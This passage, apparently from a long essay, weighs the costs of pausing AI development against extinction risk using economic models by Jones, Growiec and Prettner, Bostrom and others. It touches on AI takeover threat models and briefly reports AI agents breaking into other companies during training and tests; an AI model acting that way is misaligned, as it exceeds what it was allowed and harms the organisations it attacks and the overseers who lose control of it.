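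### What a five-year halt would cost

Suppose average income is 100 today and more capable AI would immediately raise growth to either 5% or 10% a year. A halt would keep growth at 2% for five years, after which it would jump to 5% or 10%.

| Growth with new AI | Income after 20 years, no halt | Income after 20 years, halt first | Shortfall | Time behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (AI adds nothing) | 149 | 149 | none | none |
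| 5% | 265 | 230 | 13% | 3 years |
| 10% | 673 | 461 | 31% | 4 years |

At 10% growth, the shortfall is 7% after one year of the halt and 31% after five. If the halt ends then, the shortfall stays at 31%, though the amount of money it represents grows with the economy. A ten-year halt would leave people 53% poorer than they would otherwise have been. A halt that long is plausible, since Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

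These people still become rich, but with the halt they reach an income of 673 about four years late. They permanently lose the extra income they would have had in the meantime, which over the 20 years comes to about 19 times today's annual income at 10% growth, or a little over four times at 5%. They could recover some of it if the economy grew unusually fast after the halt, but it would have to grow by 12.8% a year instead of 10% for their income to catch up by year 20.

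Some people would die before the postponed gains arrived. If development never resumed, which is a common fear about pauses, income after 20 years would be 149 instead of 673, and the gap would keep widening.

### What existing AI could still deliver

The table assumes that growth falls back to 2% during the halt, as if AI had stopped contributing. That is probably too pessimistic, because people could keep using existing models, and many businesses are still learning how to use them.

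An Anthropic study reported by TIME found that existing models alone could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth if businesses took ten years to adopt them fully. If this raises growth during the halt to 3.8%, income after 20 years is 503 rather than 461 in the 10% case, and 251 rather than 230 in the 5% case. The 5% case is then only about 6% below its no-halt figure, so most of the cost of a five-year halt disappears if AI's long-run effect is moderate.

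The 1.8 points could be too high. The researchers used people's conversations with Claude to estimate how much time they saved. Korinek and colleagues start from field trials and evidence from leading firms instead, which show a gain per task only about a quarter as large. But models have become much more capable since the study, so a halt today would leave people with better AI than the researchers considered.

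One reply to the electricity comparison is that growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI's general intelligence stopped improving in 2027, because companies would still adapt it for robots and other uses. Defenders of the comparison doubt that robots will spread so fast. They add that many proposals for a pause would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers also need, partly because they train robots in computer simulations. A rule aimed only at training more capable general models would therefore give up less than a cap on all AI computing.

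RAND, an American research institute, compared a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in Agent World, but the median difference was 2.6 points, because a minority of very fast-growing simulations pulled the average up. RAND treats its results as an upper bound because it assumed that developers had made the advanced systems safe, so anyone who uses them to estimate the growth lost by a halt is also assuming that there is no cliff.

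### Medicine

The greatest loss from delaying AI would be the deaths of people waiting for treatments. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that better health may matter more than economic growth, and that AI research might give the average person alive today several more decades of healthy life.

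The results so far are real but much smaller than those hopes. In the journal version of his essay, Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape helps researchers look for a drug, but they still have to find one and test it.

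Some AI tools have reached patients. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than those who didn't, and had 44% fewer scans to read. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose slightly in those on the highest dose and fell slightly in those on a placebo. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug saves lives.

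All three examples are specialized systems, not general models that can do almost any mental task. A halt could exempt such systems, letting researchers keep using and improving them. But Amodei's hopes rest on general AI that can do the work of scientists across biology, which is the kind of system a halt is meant to prevent.

The number of deaths caused by a halt depends on how soon cures would be found without new AI models. Suppose a disease kills 500,000 people a year, and new models would lead to a cure in eight years. If a five-year halt postpones the cure by five years, 2.5 million more people die. If researchers would have found the cure in ten years without those models, the halt delays it by only two years, and a million more people die. When most of the wait is for clinical trials, better AI saves less time, and governments could prevent some of the deaths by speeding up trials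 during the halt.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of the best time to launch superintelligence includes deaths that an earlier launch might have prevented. Anyone who counts only the money will underestimate what would be lost by waiting.

### Who would bear the losses?

A halt would cost some people more than others. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, owners of capital receive practically all the extra income. Their income in 2030 is 81% higher than it would be without AI, while workers' total income is almost unchanged. There are far fewer office and professional jobs, and they pay 11.5% less than they would without AI. Wages in other work, such as construction, are about 34% higher because employers need more workers.

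If that scenario is right, a halt would protect many office workers at the expense of electricians, builders and shareholders. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP could make up the office workers' losses and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. Nobody has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology, so many office workers might reasonably prefer the halt. The scenarios cover only the United States. People in poor countries could lose more from a delay, because extra income matters more to poorer people.

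A halt would first hurt investors and companies with money in data centres. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, reported that large technology firms were likely to spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026, and cited an estimate that spending on data centres could reach $4 trillion by 2030. Companies could still use the data centres to run existing models, but investors paid for them expecting better models to bring in many more customers. Ma (2026) reported Amodei's view that even a slight miscalculation in how much Anthropic spends could ruin the company, and a halt would upset everyone's spending plans at once.

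Adding investors' losses to the figures in the table would count some of the losses twice. A share in an AI company is valuable because people expect the company to make profits, and those profits are part of the forgone income. A crash could still cause further damage if companies defaulted on loans or laid off workers who took a long time to find other jobs.

Some people fear that a halt would sink the economy, since building data centres accounts for much of recent American growth. Yglesias (2026) argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that they are wrong to subtract the construction from GDP and assume that nothing would replace it. The workers, materials and money that now go into AI would be used elsewhere. Moving them would take time, though, and a half-finished data centre has few other uses. Announcing the halt well in advance would let companies avoid starting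 new ones, but it would also give them time to train one more generation of models before the deadline.

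## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Economists compare lost income with a chance of extinction by converting both into utility, a measure of how good a life is, with death counted as zero. A gamble on AI is worth taking if it raises people's expected utility.

Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and utility rises with the logarithm of income. Suppose also that AI would multiply everybody's income by five. A year of life would then gain ln 5, or 1.6 units, and be worth 7.6. If launching the AI carries a one-off chance p of killing everyone, people should accept that risk as long as

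(1 − p) × 7.6 > 6

The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1.6/7.6, or about 21%.

Few people would knowingly accept a one-in-five chance of extinction for a higher income. The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who rejects the answer has to reject one of the assumptions, and the logarithm is a good one to question first.

### How fast extra income loses its value

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, took the figure of 6 from evidence about how much people pay to avoid small dangers. If someone will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, economists put the value of that person's life at $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumes in a year. (Jones wrote the paper more than two years before he went to work for Anthropic.)

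An extra dollar matters less to people who already have a high income. Economists measure how quickly its value falls as income rises with a number that Jones calls γ (gamma) and others call θ (theta). When income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Logarithmic utility is the case where γ is 1.

If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no income can exceed. Let c be income as a multiple of today's. With γ = 2, and a year of life still worth 6 today, utility is 7 − 1/c. Five times today's income raises it to 6.8, and even unlimited income can't raise it above 7. The acceptable risk falls accordingly:

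| γ | Acceptable risk for five times the income | Acceptable risk for unlimited income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21% | anything short of certain death |
| 2 | 12% | 14% |
| 3 | 7% | 8% |

With γ = 1, people should accept a 99% chance of extinction for a 1% chance of unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and he notes that a large economic literature uses values above 1. With those values, the acceptable risk hardly depends on how rich AI could make people, so someone who expects growth of 30% a year can accept nearly the same risk as someone who expects 10%.

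### How long should people let the AI run?

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as people use it, but each year of use carries a chance δ (delta) of ending the world. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 6 in the United States today. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

This is the stopping rule for the bus in another form, with the expected loss of life on the left and the extra growth on the right. As people get richer, they have more to lose, so v rises and eventually they should stop.

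Jones sets g at 10%. If the risk is 1% a year, people should stop when v reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first. That takes 40 years, and the total extinction risk over that time is 33%. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, people should stop after about two and a half years.

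If the risk is 2% a year, they shouldn't start for any of the three values of γ. The expected loss of life each year would be worth 2% × 6, or 12%, while growth would add only 10%. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the time they should run AI growth from 40 years to zero.

The model also helps explain why people disagree about AI even when they accept the same facts. With γ = 2, an American on average income should tolerate a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. The limit rises to 4% for someone with half that income, whose v is 2.5, and falls to 0.8% for someone with twice the average. Jones concludes that poorer people have more reason to take the gamble. This matters because a few rich countries and companies might make the decision for everyone.

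### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when people adopt the AI. It assumes that the economy would grow 2% a year without AI, so part of the gain would come anyway. With γ = 2, this lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited income from 14% to 7%.

Jones then supposes that AI also cuts the ordinary death rate in half, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest one-off risk that people should accept in each case. (The top row uses 1.01, which is almost logarithmic.)

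| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited income | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. A tenth car is worth less than the first, but in this model each extra year of life at a given income is worth the same, apart from a 1% annual discount on future years. With that discount, a person facing a 1% annual death rate can expect the equivalent of 50 years of life, and a person facing a 0.5% rate can expect about 67. A 25% chance of immediate death would cancel that gain, which is why the figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are all a little above 25%.

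So anyone who thinks AI will mainly make people richer should accept an extinction risk of a few percent at most, while anyone who thinks it will double their lifespan could accept more than 25%. But the comparison leaves out the wait for clinical trials and the chance that people would find the treatments without the dangerous AI.

Jones also notes that the model leaves out safety research. Such research could make it best to delay using AI until the risk stops falling. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), an extension of Jones's work for non-economists, added choices about pausing. A correction in August 2025 fixed a programming error and showed that some pause was best under certain settings.

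The other limitation is that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. For any one person, both mean a 10% chance of dying. But many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to carry on, and they should accept less risk than these tables suggest.

### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) They compare an economy run by humans, which grows 1.75% a year, with one run by AI, which grows 5 to 40% a year. They argue that growth can explode only if humans hand control of the important decisions to AI, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold it back.

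They calculate how much extinction risk a planner acting for all humanity would accept in return for the faster growth. The planner's utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where C is consumption and θ plays the same role as Jones's γ. The table gives results for AI growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%.

| θ | Largest acceptable one-off risk | Largest acceptable ceiling on the yearly risk | Soonest acceptable date for certain extinction |
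| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 8.9% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 1.7% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.0088% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 0.000036% | 379 years |

The middle column covers a danger that never goes away. The yearly risk rises with consumption toward a ceiling, and the planner chooses how high a ceiling to accept. The accepted ceiling falls about a thousandfold, from 8.9% to 0.0088%, as θ rises from 0.7 to 1.5. At a yearly risk of 8.9%, humanity would almost certainly be extinct within a century, whereas at 0.0088% the chance of extinction in a century is below 1%.

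Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic. At that value, they would develop such an AI only if the one-off risk were below 0.28%. In their breakdown of the danger, someone builds the AI, it takes over, and its goals are either wrong from the start or right at first but impossible to correct when they go wrong. Giving each of these four events a 50% chance produces an overall risk of 19%, nearly 70 times the limit.

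However, most of the gap between their results and Jones's comes from an assumption that has little to do with AI. Any such model needs a level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's formula sets this level at C = 1, and judging by the figures in their tables, people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. If an average person consumes $40,000 a year, as in Jones's paper, life would be worth living on anything above about 85 cents a year.

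With θ = 1.5, people that far above the zero point already have 99.5% of the utility that any income could give them, so they should accept almost no risk in exchange for unlimited wealth. The same settings imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones's evidence supports a figure of about six. With θ = 2, the implied figure is about 47,000 years.

Jones's limits of a few percent are more believable than 0.28% because he starts from what people pay to stay alive. Under those limits, stopping is still the better choice if the risk is near the 10% or 50% that some AI researchers have suggested, as long as AI's main benefit is income.

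In Growiec and Prettner's model, even a planner with θ = 1 would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a one-off 10% extinction risk. With the economy growing 30% a year, consumption would return to its level before the cut in about seven years. Under the same settings, the planner would wait up to about eight years if a pause removed the 10% risk completely and ordinary growth continued in the meantime. With θ = 1.5, the planner would wait much longer.

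### Learning whether the technology is dangerous

All these calculations take the risk as given. They leave out the option value of waiting to find out more.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, the industries that have adopted it suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology once

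α·N − O > μ·λ·η × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − α)·N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the industry. On the right side, μ is the chance that the technology is harmful at all, λ is the rate at which the harm would appear, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the damage d, minus what the new technology still produces. ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates.

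As in Liski and Salanié's model, years without harm are evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful and assume that any harm would take an average of 20 years to appear, so the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without harm. Industries where the damage would be small should adopt the technology first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until everyone is fairly sure it is safe.

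In the model, ordinary growth is 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The damage in each industry is between one and five times its output, and half of the industries that have adopted the technology can't abandon it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows 3.8%.

Faster growth is a reason to adopt a better technology later if the damage it does exceeds what it produces, and sooner if the damage is smaller. Large damage favors delay partly because the harm grows with the technology's power, since a more capable AI can do more damage in the wrong hands. A higher growth rate also moves more of the total value into the distant future. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent stream of damage that grows 2.6% a year is worth 71 times its first year's amount, while one that grows 3.8% a year is worth 500 times its first year's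 amount. A few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison.

Companies will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. When regulators can't set a separate tax for each industry, they could let the safer industries go ahead and keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until later.

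This is a good argument for caution in using AI, but a weaker one for halting its development. In the model, the new technology keeps improving whether or not anyone adopts it. For AI, this would mean that laboratories keep developing better systems while hospitals and power companies wait to use them, which wouldn't help if the danger lies in the laboratories. The model also can't handle explosive growth, because if the new technology grew faster than the discount rate, its future value would be infinite.

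The case for waiting also assumes that people learn about the harm just by letting time pass. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if people can learn only by using AI.

His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of use, and may also cause a larger harm d. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to find out whether it is harmful before the second. If they can stop using it, they should adopt it fully whenever the chance of harm is below

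(1 + δ)·b/(d + δ·b)

where δ is now the weight on the second period. Suppose the benefit is 1, the harm is 3 and δ is 0.9. Without any learning, people should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 33%. With learning, they should use it up to a chance of 49%, because they are also buying information. If AI turns out to be harmful, they lose for one period and then stop.

If people can't stop using AI once they have started, the same numbers lead to a more cautious answer. People should adopt AI fully only if the chance of harm is below 21%. Between 21% and about 37%, they should adopt it partly, to learn something without committing everyone. Above that, they shouldn't use it at all.

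The two papers apply to different dangers. Gans's argument applies to harms such as job losses or misinformation, which people are most likely to notice once AI is in real use and can often do something about. He says the recent push for regulation mostly concerns such harms. His argument doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to use what was learned.

### People who are dying anyway

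In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette and compares it with risky heart surgery instead. A patient who refuses the operation isn't safe, because the disease will eventually kill them. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as

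(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is not a recommendation to accept that risk, because people might not value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth, and they could launch later instead of choosing between now and never. If researchers can make AI safer, waiting reduces the risk of a catastrophe, but more people die before the launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. A rate of 10% a year means that the remaining risk falls by a tenth each year, so a 50% risk falls to 45% in the first year.

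| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

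The delays are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very quickly, a short wait gives people most of the benefit, and if it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting.

In the 10% row, every wait, even the 14-year one, ends with a launch when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, whatever it was at the start. Another year of safety work would then lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and losing an 81% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about 2 points.

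When Bostrom adds a discount rate of 3% a year, the very long life is worth less today, so waiting becomes more attractive. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. It returns to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good.

The launch date people should prefer also depends on their age and health. By the same rough balance, and with safety improving 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch once the risk falls to about 50%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to about 14%. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch, and that governments that give extra weight to the worst off would have a reason to hurry.

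His preferred strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system ready to launch, then pause before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could finally study the real system. The best pause is often a few months or a few years. He also models repeated safety tests, which let developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

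In the bus analogy, this would mean driving quickly to just short of the edge and parking there to study it. That works only if the danger begins when developers release a system, but the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in 2026 did so during training and tests. Bostrom admits that there may be no single moment of launch, but he thinks the simplification is still useful.

Häggström, who was 58 when he responded to Bostrom's paper, worried that he might not live to 65. He still considered it an argument for AI accelerationism, the view that development should go faster, and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Both men care about the survival of people now alive, but they expect very different things from the next few years.

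A medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence would weaken Bostrom's case for speed. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for a safer AI, since most of them would still be alive. Their risk of dying during the wait would be about what people now face in less than ten years. Specialized medical AI, which a halt could exempt, might help produce such a breakthrough.

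### Counting future generations

Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive, and he sets aside questions such as whether AI systems could have interests of their own. He says that choosing the best date overall would require considering other factors.

Counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk if they could become rich without taking the gamble on AI. But suppose, in the fivefold-income example, that AI is the only way anyone will ever reach the higher income. Future people would then gain from a successful launch in the same proportion as people today, and the limit would stay at 21%.

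At 2% growth, income rises fivefold in about 80 years anyway. Suppose it then stays at that level with or without AI. All that AI does is bring the higher income forward, and with logarithmic utility this is worth as much as 8.5 extra years of life at the higher income. An extinction would destroy every year that humanity had left. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 8.5 divided by the number of years humanity would otherwise survive:

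| Years that count | Largest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- |
| 80 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.85% |
| 10,000 | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.00085% |

Bostrom made this kind of argument himself in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He argued that every year of delay in reaching other galaxies is a huge loss, because their resources could support an enormous number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste very little of that time, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom still describes this result as showing that very long delays can be best in theory if they make extinction less likely.

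The two papers are compatible because they include different people in their calculations. If only people now alive matter, they lose a noticeable part of their chance to benefit with each year of waiting, but the loss is almost nothing if everyone who could ever live matters equally. Between these views are people who care about their own grandchildren or don't want humanity to die out. Counting only their own remaining years of life leaves out those wishes.

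Jones found that giving the future more weight can raise the largest acceptable extinction risk if AI also lengthens lives. He lowered the discount rate and considered an AI that would bring unlimited income. With γ = 2 and no change in the death rate, the largest acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. But when the AI also halved the death rate, the limit rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This again assumes that people must launch the AI now or live with today's death rate forever. If they could launch a safer one later, future generations could live longer without the 91% risk.

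In Growiec and Prettner's tables, a lower discount rate can also either raise or lower the acceptable risk. With θ = 1 and AI growth of 30%, lowering the rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable one-off risk from 45% to 88%, because the fast-growing economy gets further ahead over time. With θ = 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility then has an upper limit, which ordinary growth would also approach in time, so giving the future more weight adds more to the loss from extinction than to the gain from faster growth.

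### Measured and guessed inputs

The models look precise, but economists have measured only some of the numbers that go into them.

| Input | Value in the models | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a year of life | about 6 years of consumption | estimates of what people pay to avoid small risks |
| Growth without AI | 1.75 to 2% a year | historical data |
| Remaining life without AI | about 40 years | population data, rounded |
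| γ or θ | 0.7 to 3 | studies of ordinary economic choices for the middle of the range |
| Growth with AI | 10% (Jones), 5 to 40% (Growiec and Prettner) | guesses, partly guided by past growth in computing power |
| Yearly extinction risk | 1 or 2% (Jones) | invented for illustration |
| Chance that the technology is harmful | 20% (Acemoglu and Lensman) | twice the median estimate in a survey of AI experts |
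| Chance of being unable to switch back | 50% (Acemoglu and Lensman) | assumption |
| Life expectancy with superintelligence | 1,400 years (Bostrom) | death rates of young adults, assuming a cure for ageing |
| Yearly reduction in AI risk | 0 to 99% (Bostrom) | assumption |

Jones describes his extinction risks as "completely made up", and the other economists also say how little anyone knows. Even the measured numbers come from situations unlike a decision about extinction risk. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might not accept $2 million for a 20% chance, although the risk and the payment are both 2,000 times as large. And γ comes mostly from choices about work, saving and investment, which didn't involve humanity's survival.

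More research could narrow some of these ranges. Economists could ask people how they would trade off income, longer life and a risk to everyone, and check whether the answers fit γ = 1 or γ = 2. The extinction risk itself seems harder to measure. Bostrom's table shows that the best length of a pause also depends on how quickly safety research reduces that risk, which developers don't yet know. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause ranges from none to more than nine years.

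## Could stopping be dangerous in itself?

A parked bus is about as safe as a bus can be, which makes the fifth premise look easier to defend than it is. If AI companies stop training more capable models, chip makers will still improve their chips, researchers will still have ideas, and a pandemic could still break out. A pause might end in a burst of faster progress, or never end.

### What builds up during a pause

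AI researchers use the word "overhang" for progress that developers could make quickly but haven't, because something is holding them back. Suppose governments ban the largest training runs for six months. Chips improve in the meantime, and programmers find methods that need less computing power. When the ban ends, companies can buy more computing power for the same money and get more out of it. Capability then rises faster than it would have without the ban, though it doesn't catch up completely, as felipecalerof explains in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*

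Joe Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall about 23-fold during a three-year pause, even without better chips. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects it to fall more slowly during a serious pause because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

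A short pause can therefore fail to provide time when it would be most useful. felipecalerof calls the range of capability just before the danger the "critical window", because models there are advanced enough for researchers to study the problem they face. Suppose capability is at 40 and rises by 10 a year, and the window runs from 60 to 80. After a one-year pause, capability rises by 15 in the first year, which makes up half the lost progress, and then by 10 a year again. Capability still takes two years to cross the window, the same as without the pause.

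| When the one-year pause begins | Time spent in the window | Time until capability reaches 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | 24 months | 48 months |
| At 40, well before the window | 24 months | 54 months |
| At 55, just before it | 20 months | 54 months |
| At 70, in the middle of it | 32 months | 56 months |

All three pauses delay the far end of the window, but only the last gives researchers more time inside it. This is a good objection to a short, early pause like the one in the 2023 letter. It is less convincing in thick fog, because the table depends on knowing where the window is. If the danger threshold could be at 45, a driver at 40 still has a reason to stop there.

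felipecalerof accepts that nobody can locate the window precisely, and concludes that governments should use brakes they can adjust, such as a cap on computing power that rises slowly. Some progress continues under a rising cap, so less pressure builds up. The cap should cover research as well as training, since final training runs use only about 10% of the computing power that companies spend on research and development.

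A permanent halt avoids the jump that would come when a temporary one ended, but the overhang still makes it harder to enforce over time. As chips and methods improve, more countries and companies can afford to break the rules, and each would gain more by doing so. Enforcement would therefore have to become stricter the longer the halt lasted, and governments would eventually have to restrict chip production and research too, or abandon the halt.

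### Would anyone start the bus again?

The opposite fear is that progress wouldn't resume. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, an essay posted on LessWrong at the end of November, wolajacy (2026) argues that only Moore's law (the long-running improvement in computer chips) and growing investment drive AI forward. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period when funding dries up, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. wolajacy reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

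If a pause might become permanent, it loses much of its option value, which depends on being able to resume. But Moore's law alone would make resuming much cheaper. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $310 million after ten years, and far more companies could afford one. AI research has already recovered from two winters, in the 1970s and the late 1980s. A crash in investment would probably delay superintelligence, perhaps by decades, but it's hard to see why the delay would be permanent. The overhang argument is another reason to doubt that it would be, since it implies that companies will rush back as soon as they can.

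In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace says she thinks there is little risk of an extremely long halt to AI development. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that later generations are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Carlsmith thinks that never building it would be a serious mistake, but also doubts that anyone could enforce such a decision.

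A simple calculation shows how likely permanence would have to be before it outweighed the benefit of a pause. Suppose, as an extreme version of wolajacy's view, that a future without superintelligence is worth nothing. Let p be the risk of extinction if development continues, p′ the risk after a pause, and q the chance that the pause becomes permanent. Pausing is better as long as

(1 − q)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

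If a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it is worthwhile unless q, the chance that the pause becomes permanent, is above 11%. If it would cut the risk from 50% to 25%, q can be as high as 33%. For someone who starts with a risk of 5% and expects a pause to halve it, the limit is only about 2.6%. The fear of permanence therefore matters most to people who already think AI is fairly safe. Anyone who sees some value in a future without superintelligence should tolerate a higher q.

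Bostrom has a milder worry, that restraint could become entrenched even without a market crash. Regulators will be blamed if they approve a disastrous system, but hardly anyone will blame them if a cure arrives ten years late. Restrictions can shape an industry for decades, as they did with nuclear power, which Scott Aaronson used as a warning against excessive caution. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds that people have delayed or given up a surprising variety of technologies, including some that once seemed nearly inevitable. This suggests that a pause on AI could last, but it also supports the worry that it could last too long.

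One remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless governments renew it. Carlsmith suggests such clauses for the institutions that would enforce restraint, partly because a body powerful enough to stop everyone else's AI could abuse that power. But a sunset clause might end the rule before AI is safe. Allowing development to resume only once a set condition is met avoids that problem, provided that developers can realistically meet it.

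### Dangers that continue while the bus is parked

Stopping AI development wouldn't prevent pandemics or wars, but a safe superintelligence might help prevent them. How much this matters depends on whether a danger grows with time or with progress. Gan modeled that distinction for AI systems, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply it to technology as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

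They use "state risk" for a danger that adds up over time, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, and "transition risk" for one that comes with a new step, such as an untried experiment.

For state risk, faster progress can be safer. Suppose existing technology carries a 0.2% risk of extinction each year until people develop good defences. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend only 50 years in danger and the total risk falls to about 10%. If progress stops before the defences exist, the danger continues indefinitely, and the chance of extinction reaches about 86% after a thousand years.

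Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner add a second reason to prefer growth. As in Jones's model, richer people have more to lose, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Risk may then rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar idea about pollution and income. Growth increases the risk during the dangerous years but shortens that period. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

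With transition risk, however, a given set of experiments carries the same total risk whether people run them over ten years or fifty. If hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, faster growth raises the total. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) calls the instinct to slow down "structurally misguided", but the passage it quotes from the paper includes this exception.

The two kinds of risk can be combined in a short formula. Let g be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. The total background risk is a/g, since faster progress means fewer years of exposure. If doubling the pace makes each step twice as dangerous, the total transition risk is b·g. Their sum is smallest when

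g = √(a/b)

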